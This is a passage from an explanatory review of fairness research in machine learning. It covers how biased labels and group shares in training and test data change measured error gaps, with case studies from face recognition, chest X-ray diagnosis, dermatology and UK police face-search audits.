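Removing most of a group's records hardly changed the gap. Removing all of them widened it significantly in only two of the eight comparisons, from 8 to 21 points for women in Adult and from 1 to 6 points for women in the X-ray data. In Adult, mislabelling a fifth of the positives widened the gap as much as removing every woman did.

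Label bias seems to create little disparity between groups in Folktables and COMPAS, probably because the features in these datasets are poor predictors of ethnicity. A model could predict the group with an AUC of only 0.68 in Folktables and 0.69 in COMPAS, compared with 0.93 for gender in Adult and 0.998 in the X-rays. As in the theory, label bias harms both groups when the model can't separate them. In Folktables, the gap was small because the true-positive rate fell for white people as well.

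Ceccon and colleagues conclude that the fairness literature overemphasizes under-representation, and that records with biased labels can be worse than no records. With a fifth of the positives mislabelled, six of the eight comparisons showed a smaller gap when the disadvantaged group was left out of training than when it was included. This is weak evidence, because in five of those six the difference was smaller than its standard deviation.

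Their conclusion also shouldn't be applied to groups that need different cuts, as in the earlier example of a shared cut. The results suggest that such groups were uncommon in the datasets they chose. The next section covers experiments that change group shares in image collections, which test the question more directly.

### Which fairness corrections worked

Legast and colleagues' eight corrections work in different ways, and most helped against some biases but not others. The table describes their effects on clean test data and leaves out random selection, which did too little harm to need correcting.

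| Correction | What it does | With label bias | With self-selection or malicious selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighing | Weights the training records so that both groups have the same share of positives | Mostly helps, but can hurt when the bias is strong | Works well |
| Massaging | Changes the training labels of borderline people until the shares match | Improves fairness, with mixed effects on accuracy | Creates new unfairness |
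| Leaving out the group | Trains the model without the sex of the student | Helps, unless the bias affects most of the data | Works well |
| Equalized-odds adjustment | Changes some predictions at random to equalize error rates on the biased data | Unreliable, and usually costs accuracy | Somewhat better, but still unreliable |
| Calibrated adjustment | Gives some people their group's average prediction | No help, or harmful | No help, or harmful |
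| Reject option, equal shares | Changes uncertain predictions in favour of the disadvantaged group until the shares match | Best when the bias is moderate or strong | Creates new unfairness |
| Reject option, equal opportunity or average odds (two versions) | The same, but aims for similar error rates on the biased data | Often improves fairness, with mixed effects on accuracy | Varies, but harmful with self-selection |

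Massaging and the reject option fail under self-selection because it removes most of the weak male students from the data, and those who remain pass more often than the female students. Both methods can change labels only in favour of the group that the developer has named as disadvantaged, in this case the male students, so they add to the advantage that the biased data already gives male students.

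Several corrections improved both fairness and accuracy on the clean test data, so there was no trade-off here either. Equalized odds and demographic parity also improved together. Both results depend on the two sexes having almost equal pass rates to begin with. Leaving out the student's sex worked for the same reason, and Legast and colleagues expect it to work less well where other features reveal the group.

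In 2023, Sharma and colleagues ran a broader test of fairness methods. They damaged the training data in 110 ways and left the test data unchanged. One hundred of these combined ten levels of missing positives with ten levels of missing negatives, and the other ten used different levels of mislabelled positives. An ordinary logistic regression trained on the undamaged data was often both fairer and more accurate than most of the fairness methods trained on damaged data.

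### Outlines drawn too small

*Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (Parikh, Frank and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest case of the measured gap between groups and the true gap moving in opposite directions. Segmentation means deciding whether each pixel of an image belongs to some object. The label is therefore an outline, and the typical labelling error is to draw it too tight or too loose.

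One experiment used 30,000 photographs of faces with outlines that the researchers treated as correct. They then shrank the outlines on a share of the women's photographs and left the men's unchanged. A model's score is the area shared by its outline and the label, divided by the total area covered by either. The gap is the men's average score minus the women's.

| Share of women's outlines shrunk | Gap measured on the damaged labels | Gap on the original labels |
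|---|---|---|
| 50% | 11.4 points | 5.5 points |
| 75% | 10.0 points | 17.0 points |

An evaluator with only the damaged labels would have seen a slight improvement while the true gap tripled. When Parikh and colleagues shrank all the women's outlines, the true gap reached 21 points.

Most of this probably happens because a model that minimizes its errors follows the majority of the labels. Shrinking a label removes the rim of the face. If most of the women's labels still include the rim, the model includes it too, so its outlines are nearly right but disagree with every shrunken label. Once most of the labels leave out the rim, the model does too, and its outlines match most of the labels but are wrong about the faces. The bell-curve example had the same tipping point, when half of B's positives were mislabelled.

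A smaller experiment with images of cells shows the same crossover. Labelers were told to draw either tight or loose outlines, and the loose ones were about 4% larger on average. With loose outlines on half of one group's images, the measured gap was 1.8 points and the true gap was 1.3. With loose outlines on all of them, the measured gap was 3.0 and the true gap was 3.8. These differences are small, but as with the faces, the measured gap went from overstating the true gap to understating it.

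Enlarging half of the women's outlines exaggerated the gap, giving a measured gap of 8.3 points when the true gap was 1.7. Shrinking half of them also exaggerated it, giving a measured gap of 11.4 points when the true gap was 5.5. Shrinking hid the gap only at 75%. These figures contradict Parikh and colleagues' own account, which contrasts the two kinds of damage and describes shrinking as hiding the gap at 50%.

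Penalizing unequal error rates during training didn't help, because the developer has to calculate those rates from the damaged labels. When half of the women's outlines were shrunk, the true gap was 5.7 points with the penalty and 5.5 without it. Parikh and colleagues reduced the gap to 0.5 points by training a model that learns each group's outlining style and then draws every outline in the men's style. To use this method, a developer has to know which group has the better labels.

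The same study also included a test for label errors that needed no clean labels. It counted the pixels where a model confidently disagreed with the label. The suspected error rate for women rose from 3.1% to 15.0% when half of their outlines were too small, while the rate for men stayed near 3%. The signal weakened when all the women's outlines were too small, because the model had learned to draw them too small as well.

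### Datasets with two sets of labels

In all these experiments except the one with cells, a formula determined the errors, and real prejudice may be messier. *A New Benchmarking Dataset for Fair ML* (Lenders and Calders, 2022) therefore presents a dataset in which each person has two labels, one that the person deserves and one from human decision-makers who were biased against men. Their longer paper, *Real-life performance of fairness interventions* (2023), argues that simulated data is unlikely to have the complexity and noise of real decisions.

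In *ABCFair*, Defrance, Buyl and De Bie (2024) compared fairness methods on these data, which contain 856 records of school students. The biased labels are people's guesses about how each student would do, and the fairer labels are the students' actual results. Defrance and colleagues trained every model on the guesses.

The fairer models were less accurate when scored against the guesses but more accurate when scored against the actual results. The methods that seemed to offer the best compromise between fairness and accuracy on the guesses did worse on the actual results. So the reversal that Wick and colleagues produced with simulated errors also occurs with real human errors.

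This is still one small dataset, and Defrance and colleagues note that datasets with two sets of labels are rare. They also expect the actual results to contain some bias, because a school's grades may not be fair either.

### How correct is the "correct" data?

The same doubt applies to every experiment that starts from real records. Legast and colleagues assume that each student got the result they deserved and that the students in the data are typical. They chose datasets with similar pass rates for both sexes partly to make these assumptions plausible, but similar pass rates can't prove them. They suggest that the 5.7-point difference in the Portuguese course could be a historical bias.

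Ceccon and colleagues call a test set "unbiased" if it is a random sample of the original dataset, without the bias they added. For COMPAS, the "correct" labels are therefore the same arrest records whose gaps Fogliato and colleagues examined. The experiment can still show how much harm an additional bias does, but not how unfair the model is to real defendants, because the original data may already hide part of the disparity between groups.

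Synthetic data, which is invented from scratch, avoids this problem because the researcher decides what is true. For that reason, Akpinar and colleagues, who published software for these experiments in 2022, strongly recommend using it unless the user understands the biases in a real dataset very well. But how realistic synthetic data is depends on the researcher's assumptions.

Some of the real datasets are also very small. In Legast and colleagues' label-bias experiments, each of the ten test sets from the Portuguese course has about 65 students, of whom only about ten failed, so one changed prediction can move the FPR for boys by about 20 points. Averaging over the ten test sets helps. The four datasets also come from only two sources and differ in size, sex ratio and pass rate, and Legast and colleagues say they can't tell which of these differences made a correction work in one dataset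 and fail in another.

Real records probably contain several biases together, but Legast and colleagues inserted one at a time. Wick and colleagues combined two, keeping label bias at 20% while removing more and more of the disadvantaged group's positives from the training data. Two corrections that relied on the training data overshot and became unfair to the other group. A third remained almost perfectly fair, because it measured fairness on a separate, unlabelled sample that the selection bias had not affected.

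A developer who doesn't know the mixture of biases in the data has little basis for choosing a correction. The reject option with equal shares was the best of the eight corrections against strong label bias, but it made results worse when weak male students were missing from the data. Both biases can produce the same pass rates in the records.

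## Experiments that vary group shares in training and test images

In face identification, a computer compares a photo of an unknown person (the probe) with photos of known people (the gallery) and returns the closest match. Police search mugshots this way. The task suits a study of training and test data because the gallery is the test set, and an experimenter can change who is in it without retraining the model. Face verification, a simpler task, only checks whether two photos show the same person, as when a phone unlocks.

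Cherepanova, Reich and colleagues (2022), in *A Deep Dive into Dataset Imbalance and Bias in Face Identification*, changed the share of men in the training photos, then in the gallery, then in both. They used CelebA, a collection of celebrity photos labelled male or female. Each training set had 70,000 photos of 3,967 people, none of whom appeared in the galleries, and the ratio of men to women ranged from 0:10 to 10:0. They used each gallery photo in turn as the probe and counted a search as correct if the closest remaining photo showed the same person. A wrong result is both a miss and a false match, because the search returns someone else instead of the right person.

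The table shows accuracy for one of their six models, a large network called ResNet-152 trained with a method called CosFace.

| Share of men | Only training varies: men, women | Only the gallery varies: men, women | Both vary together: men, women |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90.2%, 89.4% | 98.1%, 94.3% | 94.3%, 90.6% |
| 50% | 93.6%, 89.7% | 97.4%, 94.7% | 94.6%, 91.2% |
| 90% | 95.1%, 87.2% | 97.1%, 95.8% | 95.4%, 93.1% |

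(The middle column is higher throughout because those models learned from all 140,000 available photos.)

Adding men to the training data raised accuracy for men and, at high shares of men, lowered it for women. The first few people from a group make the most difference. With no men in training, accuracy for men was 85.4%, and making a tenth of the people male raised it to 90.2%. Adding men to the gallery had the opposite effect, lowering accuracy for men and raising it for women.

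The last column simulates a random split, which gives the training data and the gallery the same share of men. The two effects then oppose each other. As the share of men rises from 50% to 90%, the gap between men and women on a balanced gallery doubles from 3.9 to 7.9 points, but the gap measured after a random split would shrink from 3.4 to 2.3 points. Measured accuracy for women would even improve as women became scarce in the training data. In all six models, the gap on a balanced gallery at least roughly doubled while the gap after a random split shrank, though only slightly in two of them.

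Cherepanova and colleagues conclude that a random split can badly understate a model's bias, but whether it does depends on where the model will be used. If a police force's gallery is 90% male and about the size of the test gallery, the small gap measured on the random split is accurate for that force. The random split understates the gap if the model will search a gallery with many more women, such as a database of driving licences.

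### More people to be confused with

The rule that a group's share of the test data leaves its error rates unchanged doesn't apply to identification, because it assumes that each person's score doesn't depend on who else is in the data. That assumption holds for a classifier that reads X-rays, since removing other patients from the test set doesn't change anyone's X-ray. In identification, everyone else in the gallery is a possible wrong answer, so adding people makes the task harder.

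Adding people to a face recognition gallery mostly makes identification harder for those who resemble the people added. *Are you In or Out (of gallery)?* (Bhatta, Dhakal and colleagues, 2025) notes that wrong top matches from another demographic group are rare. In the documented false arrests, the person arrested belonged to the same demographic group as the person in the photo.

Drozdowski, Rathgeb and Busch (2021), in *Demographic Fairness in Face Identification*, call the result the watchlist imbalance effect and show how to calculate it. They consider systems that report a match whenever two photos are similar enough, so "positive" here means a reported match. Let P₁ be the chance that photos of two different people count as a match. If the probe shows someone who isn't in a gallery of N people, the chance of at least one false match is

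P_N = 1 − (1 − P₁)^N

With two groups, x and y, the chance for a probe from group x is

P_N(x) = 1 − (1 − P₁(x, x))^(N_x) × (1 − P₁(x, y))^(N_y)

where N_x and N_y are the numbers of people from each group in the gallery.

Suppose a face recognition system falsely matches two people of the same sex once in 100,000 comparisons, and a man and a woman once in a million. In a gallery of 5,000 women and 5,000 men, a search has a 5.4% chance of a false match for either sex. With 9,000 women and 1,000 men, the chance is 8.7% for a woman and 1.9% for a man. The system still compares any two faces in the same way, so its false match rates in verification would remain equal for men and women.

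Drozdowski and colleagues tested the formula on MORPH, a collection of mugshot-style photos, using about 13,000 people and a well-known model called ArcFace. The model falsely matched two different women almost four times as often as two different men. Women therefore had more false matches when the gallery was balanced, and a larger share of women widened the gap. The rates were nearly identical when three quarters of the gallery were men, and men had more false matches when 90% were men. An evaluator who used the three-quarters-male gallery would have missed the model's much greater tendency to confuse women with each other.

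The formula explains why. If we ignore matches between the sexes, the expected number of false matches is the error rate times the number of people in the gallery of the probe's sex. If women's error rate is four times men's, the expected number is the same for women and men when women make up a fifth of the gallery. In the experiment, the formula somewhat overestimated the chance of a false match but closely predicted the ratio between the sexes.

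Drozdowski and colleagues also give a version of the formula for any number of groups. NIST, the US standards agency, set out the same calculation in its 2022 note *Relating 1:1 and 1:N False Positive Rates*, but warned that it fails for a significant minority of search programs. These programs don't simply compare the probe with each person in turn, and some keep their false-positive rate constant as the gallery grows, so an evaluator has to run the searches. Matches between groups can also matter, for example between teenage boys and girls. In an earlier test of search programs, the *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019), NIST filled each gallery with two groups in equal numbers. This removes the effect of imbalance, but NIST says it did not design these experiments to mimic any particular real use.

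### More photos of each person

Cherepanova and colleagues also kept the numbers of men and women equal and varied how many photos each person had. When the ratio of men's to women's photos was 8:2, the training data held about 14 photos of each man and between three and four of each woman. ResNet-152 then identified 92.8% of men's photos and 75.3% of women's on a balanced gallery. When the gallery had the same 8:2 ratio, it identified 92.2% of men's photos and 48.3% of women's.

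This time the two effects add up. More photos of a person in training help the model, and more photos in the gallery give each search more chances to find the right person. A random split therefore overstates the gap, at 43.9 points compared with 17.5 for a balanced gallery. An evaluator who knows only that "women are under-represented" can't tell whether the measured gap is too small or too large, because that depends on whether the data include too few women or too few photos of each woman.

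Some of the harm in training came from the common practice of giving every person equal weight, which repeats the few photos of each woman many times. Unequal numbers of photos did less harm to models trained without this practice.

Newer work confirms both gallery effects but suggests that they depend on image quality. Pangelinan, Bhatta and colleagues (2026), in *Rank-1 Identity Consensus Predicts Gallery Enrollment in 1:N Face Matching*, searched galleries that contained only Black men, so no other group could influence the results. They ran ten separately trained copies of the AdaFace model and counted how often all ten returned the same person. When all ten agreed and the person in the probe image was in the gallery, the match was correct at least 97% of the time.

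| Gallery | Sharp probe photos | Probes reduced to 18 × 18 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| 2,500 men, two photos each | 100% | 91.4% |
| 12,500 men, two photos each | 100% | 84.3% |
| 12,926 men, one photo each | 99.9% | 78.1% |
| 12,926 men, four photos each | 100% | 88.6% |

With sharp photos, the number of people in the gallery and the number of photos per person made practically no difference to accuracy. With blurry photos, like stills from a surveillance camera, accuracy fell with more people and rose with more photos per person, as in the 2022 experiment. These galleries are small, though. *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (2026) cites a study of galleries of 1,000 to 64,000 people in which accuracy fell by about the same amount each time the gallery grew by a given factor. National databases can hold millions of people, so accuracy may suffer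 there even with sharp photos.

### Sex shares in chest X-rays

Diagnosis is an ordinary classification task, so each sex's error rates should depend on the ratio of men to women in the training set but not on the ratio in the test set.

In *Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis* (2020), Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues trained models to detect 14 conditions on chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health. Women made up 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the training images. Men and women had the same number of images for each condition, so the ratio of positives to negatives could not shift the cutoff for one sex. The researchers repeated the experiment with 20 random splits, tested each sex separately, and confirmed their results on a second X-ray collection, CheXpert.

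Models trained on one sex did worse on the other. Even when one sex made up 25% of the training data, models did significantly worse on it, on average, than when the data was balanced. Raising a sex's share from 50% to 100% didn't significantly improve results for that sex, so the balanced model was about as good for each sex as one trained on that sex alone. This is the strongest result in favour of balancing, since neither sex does significantly worse under it. Larrazabal and colleagues measured AUC (here, how well a model ranks sick patients above healthy ones), which doesn't depend on a threshold, so the results don't show how much of the harm would be false alarms and how much would be misses.

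Weng, Bigdeli and colleagues (2023), in *Are Sex-based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias*, repeated the experiment on both collections with one image per patient, because some patients had more than a hundred. Each sex's share of the training images still mattered, strongly for some conditions, but didn't explain all the gaps. For pneumothorax (a collapsed lung), models tested on NIH images did better on men even when trained only on women, while those tested on CheXpert did better on women whatever the training share.

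Weng and colleagues then trained pneumothorax models on each collection and tested them on the other. A large gap between the sexes appeared only when the test images came from the NIH, regardless of where the training images came from. This suggests that the cause lies in the test data, such as image quality, the mix of patients or wrong labels. They found signs of many wrong labels, discussed in a later section. To test whether the gap arose because breast tissue obscures women's lungs, they cropped out the lower two fifths of every image, but the gap remained.

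### Does balanced training data close the gaps?

In face recognition, training on equal shares of each group usually doesn't produce equal accuracy. *How Does Gender Balance In Training Data Affect Face Recognition Accuracy?* (2020) tested the common assumption that it does, using seven training sets with different shares of women. *Exploring Causes of Demographic Variations In Face Recognition Accuracy* (2023) reports results from that line of work. For white people in MORPH, a balanced training set gave 99.2% accuracy for men and 97.5% for women. The gap was smallest when women made up 75% of the training data, at 98.6% for men and 97.6% for women.

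Women gained almost nothing from that change, and the gap narrowed because men did worse. The same thing happened in Cherepanova and colleagues' experiment. When only 10% of the people in the training data were men, all six models were about equally accurate for men and women. A developer who looked only at the gap would count this as a success, but accuracy for women was within a point of what it had been with balanced data.

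Group shares in the training data can't be the only cause of these gaps, because Cherepanova and colleagues found that untrained networks with random weights also identified men more accurately on a balanced gallery.

Linghu, Mohammad and colleagues (2026) studied race in *Bias Mitigation in Face Recognition via Demographic-based Supervised Contrastive Learning*. They trained the same network on a dataset balanced across four ethnic groups and on a larger, unbalanced one. They measured inequality on a scale from 0, where all groups have the same error rate, to 1, where all the errors fall on one group. In verification, a false positive occurs when the system matches images of two different people, and a false negative occurs when it fails to match two images of the same person.

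| Training data | Test set | Inequality in FPR | Inequality in FNR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | Racial Faces in the Wild | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| Unbalanced | Racial Faces in the Wild | 0.64 | 0.06 |
| Balanced | Balanced Faces in the Wild | 0.44 | 0.20 |
| Unbalanced | Balanced Faces in the Wild | 0.82 | 0.13 |

Balancing the training data nearly halved the inequality in false positives on one test set, which contains the hardest pairs of lookalikes within each ethnic group, but did not reduce it on the other, which contains random pairs. Inequality in false negatives was higher with balanced data on both test sets. The training collections also differ in size, so these results may not be due to balance alone.

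Linghu and colleagues argue that face recognition runs at thresholds where false positives are very rare, so the false positive rate depends on a few unusually similar pairs of faces. Balancing can improve a group's typical scores without affecting those pairs. They also criticize the common practice of comparing accuracy after giving each group its own best threshold, because it makes a system look fairer than it would be with the single threshold used in deployment.

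Other recent results favour balancing. *Auditing and Mitigating Bias in Gender Classification Algorithms* (2025) examines programs that label a face male or female. A balanced training set cut the largest gap in true-positive rates between racial groups by more than half, with a modest loss of overall accuracy. *SynthFaces* (2026) describes a balanced collection of artificial faces. A model trained on it was less accurate overall than one trained on another collection, Vec2Face, but its average ratio between racial groups' error rates was 1.10, compared with 1.53. The two collections probably differ in more than their balance. In *WIDER-FAIR* (2026), Moussi, Ronval and colleagues left one ethnic group at a time out of the training data for a face detector. The disparity increased most when they left out Black people.

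### When a group's share matters

In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation for these mixed results. They trained models on a random sample of a dataset, then trained them further on sets of a fixed size in which one group's share ranged from 0% to 100%. The table shows the estimated change over that range in a group's balanced accuracy, which is the average of the true-positive rate and the true-negative rate.

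| Task | Groups | Change in accuracy from 0% to 100% |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid around the lungs, chest X-rays | Women and men | 0.4 points |
| Fluid around the lungs, chest X-rays | White and non-white patients | −0.3 points |
| Fluid around the lungs, chest X-rays | Front and side views | 3.4 points |
| Malignant skin lesions | Women and men | 5.8 points |
| Malignant skin lesions | Source of the images | 12.9 points |

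How differently the model internally represented the two groups when they had the same diagnosis was a better predictor of how much a group would benefit than its scarcity in the original sample or its original accuracy. Neither of those predicted the benefit consistently. If the representations overlap, what the model learns from men also works for women, but if they are far apart, the model needs examples of both. In a toy version, a model that sorted digits into odd and even did about as well on green digits after further training on red ones alone, but much worse on digits above 5 after further training on only lower ones.

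This resembles the earlier finding that wrong labels for one group do the most damage when a model can tell the groups apart. Alloula and colleagues prove a limited version: if the groups' representations nearly coincide, changing the shares can't alter a group's accuracy much more than it alters overall accuracy. When they trained a model to keep the representations closer together, it became less sensitive to group shares, though they call this evidence preliminary.

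The small effect of sex on these X-rays seems to conflict with Larrazabal and colleagues' results. One likely reason is that the first round of training for Alloula and colleagues' models included images of both sexes, so even a model with a "0%" share of women had been trained on some. Many developers are now in that position because they adapt large general models. When Alloula and colleagues adapted two such models for radiology, balancing the extra data by sex or race had little effect, while balancing it by scan type or angle of view raised average accuracy across groups by two or three points.

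## Audits that replaced an unrepresentative test set

Unlike the researchers in the previous section, an outside auditor usually can't retrain the classifier, because companies sell access to it without revealing its training data. But the auditor can test it on people whom the usual test sets mostly leave out.

Suresh and Guttag give ImageNet, a standard collection of 1.2 million labelled photos, as an example of lopsided data. About 45% of the photos come from the United States, 1% from China and 2.1% from India. A classifier trained on ImageNet was worse at recognizing bridegrooms in photos from Pakistan or India than in Western ones. A test on photos held back from ImageNet would contain few pictures of South Asian bridegrooms, so these errors would hardly affect the score.

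### Gender Shades

The best-known audit of this kind, *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), tested commercial programs from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese service Face++ that label a face as male or female. It first examined two collections of faces that developers used as benchmarks, IJB-A and Adience. People with lighter skin made up 79.6% of IJB-A and 86.2% of Adience. Only 4.4% of the people in IJB-A were women with darker skin.

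Buolamwini and Gebru then built a new test set from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in three African and three Nordic countries. They classified skin tone on the Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists use. Darker-skinned women made up 21.3% of the new set.

| Program | Overall error | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 20.8% | 6.0% | 0.0% |
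| Face++ | 10.0% | 34.5% | 0.7% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 34.7% | 12.0% | 0.3% |

If "female" is the positive label, the figures for women are FNRs and those for men are FPRs. Splitting the results by both sex and skin tone was essential because Face++ was as accurate for darker men as for lighter men. A single figure for everyone with darker skin would have hidden how badly it did on darker women.

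### How a small group disappears from the score

Suppose Microsoft's program had the same error rates on IJB-A as on the parliamentarians. Multiplying each group's share of IJB-A by its error rate gives the overall error:

4.4% × 20.8% (darker women) + 16.0% × 6.0% (darker men) + 20.2% × 1.7% (lighter women) + 59.4% × 0% (lighter men) = 2.2%

The program would be 97.8% accurate overall while mislabelling a fifth of darker-skinned women. If Microsoft fixed all of the program's errors on those women, overall accuracy would rise only to 98.7%.

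In this example, the error rate for darker-skinned women is correct, but the evaluator hasn't reported it. Reporting it wouldn't help much, because only about 22 of the 500 people in IJB-A are darker-skinned women. If the program mislabelled five of them, the 95% interval for their error rate would run from 10% to 43%. The new test set has about 270 such women, which narrows the margin to about 5 percentage points either way.

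A group's measured error rate can also be wrong because the people tested are not typical of the group, and the new test set has this weakness. Members of parliament are mostly middle-aged, and their official portraits are usually well lit and taken from the front. In the audit, the programs did much worse on portraits of darker-skinned women, but their error rates on holiday snaps or security footage could be quite different.

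### What changed after the audit

*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test in August 2018, after the companies had learned of the results. The error rate for darker women had fallen from 20.8% to 1.5% for Microsoft, from 34.5% to 4.1% for Face++ and from 34.7% to 17.0% for IBM. The paper also tested Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had left out. Amazon mislabelled 31.4% of darker women and Kairos 22.5%.

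This suggests that being named in the audit prompted the companies to improve, but there were only five companies, and nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos on these portraits in 2017. The three named companies also knew what kind of faces the auditors would use, so their better results on the same portraits are weaker evidence of better results on other faces.

Neither audit could show why the programs had failed. A natural explanation is that the training data contained too few darker-skinned women, and the companies may have fixed the problem by adding more. But a badly placed threshold or poorly exposed photos could also produce a gap in error rates, and in the previous section's experiments even untrained networks identified men more accurately than women. Measuring how much the training data contributes requires changing it while keeping everything else the same.

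### Skin cancer on dark skin

A medical audit came closer to doing this. In *Disparities in dermatology AI performance on a diverse, curated clinical image set*, Daneshjou, Vodrahalli and colleagues (2022) assembled the Diverse Dermatology Images, 656 photos of skin lesions from Stanford's clinics. Biopsies confirmed every diagnosis. The 208 photos of light skin and 207 of dark skin came from patients matched on age, sex and type of diagnosis, and the rest show skin tones in between. "Positive" means malignant.

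Three existing models had AUCs 27% to 36% lower on these photos than on their original test data. The largest drop was from 0.88 to 0.56, which is little better than guessing. At the thresholds the models normally used, DeepDerm missed 31% of the cancers on light skin and 77% of those on dark skin, while ModelDerm missed 59% and 88%. The third model missed most cancers regardless of skin tone.

Skin tone explains only part of the drop, because the models also did badly on light skin. The photos show only lesions that a doctor thought worth a biopsy, so they probably include few of the easy cases that are common in other collections. This is another example of the spectrum effect. The comparison between light and dark skin is more informative than the overall drop, since both groups of patients were selected the same way.

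Daneshjou and colleagues then trained the models further on some of the new photos and tested them on the others. The performance gap between light and dark skin closed. This is better evidence about training data than an audit alone can give, because the researchers changed the data and measured the effect. It still doesn't isolate the effect of skin tone, since the new photos also included uncommon diseases and diagnoses confirmed by biopsy. The test photos also came from the same clinics as the added training photos, so the gap might reopen elsewhere.

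Dermatologists who judged the photos by eye were also less accurate on dark skin, so collections labeled this way may have label bias.

### Searching police photos

In its 2019 *Face Recognition Vendor Test*, NIST compared 189 programs using 18 million photos. When the programs compared two photos at a time, false-positive rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to 100, far more than false-negative rates did. False-positive rates were typically highest for people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and lowest for Eastern Europeans. Several programs developed in China did not have higher false-positive rates for East Asians. This is consistent with training data affecting error rates, but NIST couldn't test that explanation because it didn't have the training data.

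More recent figures come from Britain, where police compare photos of unknown people with about 19 million custody photos. The Home Office's *Summary* (December 2025) puts the number of searches at around 25,000 a month. The Home Office had commissioned a test of the Cognitec program used for these searches, and the National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports the results.

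The laboratory used photos of 401 volunteers, mostly actors and extras, along with some police cadets. It searched for them among 180,000 real custody photos, with 30,000 from each combination of two sexes and three ethnic groups. In this test, a false positive is a search that returns at least one person above the threshold when the person searched for isn't in the database. A false negative is a search that fails to return the person searched for when they are in the database.

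| Threshold | FNR, everyone | FPR, white | FPR, Asian | FPR, Black | FPR, Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 8.1% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.85 | 2.6% | 0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 1.0% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 0.5% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 0.2% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |

The size of the gap depends on the threshold and on whether it is expressed as a ratio or a difference. At 0.80, the FPR for Black people is more than 100 times the rate for white people, although the white rate appears to be based on a single person's photos. At 0.70, it is only about four times as high, but the difference is 39 percentage points, compared with 5 at 0.80. At 0.90, the program produces no false positives but misses 13% of Black people, 9% of white people and 2% of Asian people. An evaluator who reported only one threshold and one kind of error could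 support very different conclusions, depending on which they chose.

Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that police leaders raised the threshold to reduce the bias, then reversed the decision after forces complained of getting fewer leads. The higher setting had cut the share of searches with a potential match from 56% to 14%. Some of the missing leads would have been false, so we can't tell from this drop how many correct matches the police lost. In the laboratory's test, raising the threshold from 0.70 to 0.80 lost fewer than one correct match in a hundred, but those searches used good photos.

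### Who ends up on the list

In a database search, a false match mainly threatens the person in the database, who may become a suspect. False matches tend to come from the same group as the person police are looking for, so the mix of people police search for affects who appears on the list of possible matches.

The National Physical Laboratory estimated this effect at a threshold of 0.70. When each group made up an equal share of the searches, Black women were 37% of the top-ranked false matches and white men were 4%. Black women account for about 1% of police arrests and white men for about 69%. When the laboratory weighted the searches to match those arrests, Black women were 9% of the top-ranked false matches and white men were 29%, so Black women were still heavily over-represented relative to their share of the searches.

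The balanced database is also artificial. If the 19 million custody photos had the same mix as the arrests, about 190,000 would show Black women, six times as many as in the test, and about 13 million would show white men, more than 400 times as many as in the test. Given the watchlist imbalance effect, false-positive rates would probably be higher than in the test for both groups and increase more for white men.

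The photos aren't typical either. The volunteers' faces were in focus and unobstructed, with about 200 pixels between the eyes, whereas police often search with images from security cameras, doorbells or social media. In November 2026 the police inspectorate reported that some users had searched with blurred photos or photos of several people, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which summarizes Guardian coverage. The inspectors also found that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities, and that some investigators didn't know they had to look for other evidence before acting on a match.

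An audit's results also apply only to the version tested. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* reports that the police were using version 5.5 of Cognitec's program when 5.9 was available. Cognitec told the outlet that later versions were much less biased.

### A test with no errors

The Home Office has bought a replacement from another company, Idemia. The laboratory ran the same kind of test on it and found that the program made no errors at any threshold from 3,052 to 3,981 on Idemia's scale, so every group had an FPR and an FNR of zero (*Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm*, 2025).

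Differences appeared outside that range. At a threshold low enough to give an overall FPR of 5%, the FPR was 9.1% for Black women and 3.2% for white women, though the differences by ethnicity and sex weren't statistically significant. At a threshold high enough to give an overall FNR of 5%, the FNR was 9.8% for Black women and 4.7% for Black men, a statistically significant difference.

Idemia's program is clearly better than Cognitec's on these photos. But a test that a program passes perfectly can't show which group the program would fail first under harder conditions. Blurred photos would tend to lower the scores of correct matches, which might shrink or eliminate the safe range. The test included only 60 Black women, so even with a perfect result for them, the program could still make errors for up to about 5% of Black women. In its *Summary* (2025) of the Idemia test, the Home Office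 said it would monitor the program's accuracy and fairness in use and could change the settings.

### Seven false alerts

Live face recognition compares passers-by with a watchlist and alerts officers to possible matches. For its *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026), the laboratory used videos of the same volunteers walking past police cameras in London and Cardiff, about ten times each. The watchlist had 180,000 faces.

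| Threshold | False alerts | FPR, white | FPR, Black | FPR, Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 48 | 0.12% | 3.52% | 5.02% |
| 50 | 21 | 0% | 1.71% | 2.67% |
| 55 | 7 | 0% | 0.54% | 0.83% |
| 63 | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Some police deployments have used a threshold of 55. At that setting, only three volunteers set off the seven false alerts, and the published rates imply that one of them, a Black woman, caused five. The differences between groups weren't statistically significant, so the system was equitable by the laboratory's criteria, but the laboratory acknowledged that seven alerts were too few to reveal a difference.

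This criterion makes a small test easier to pass than a large one. The differences were significant at 50 and below, and Black women always had the highest rate. There is no evidence that the differences disappear at 55. A fairer conclusion is that false alerts are rare at 55 and that the test was too small to measure the gap.

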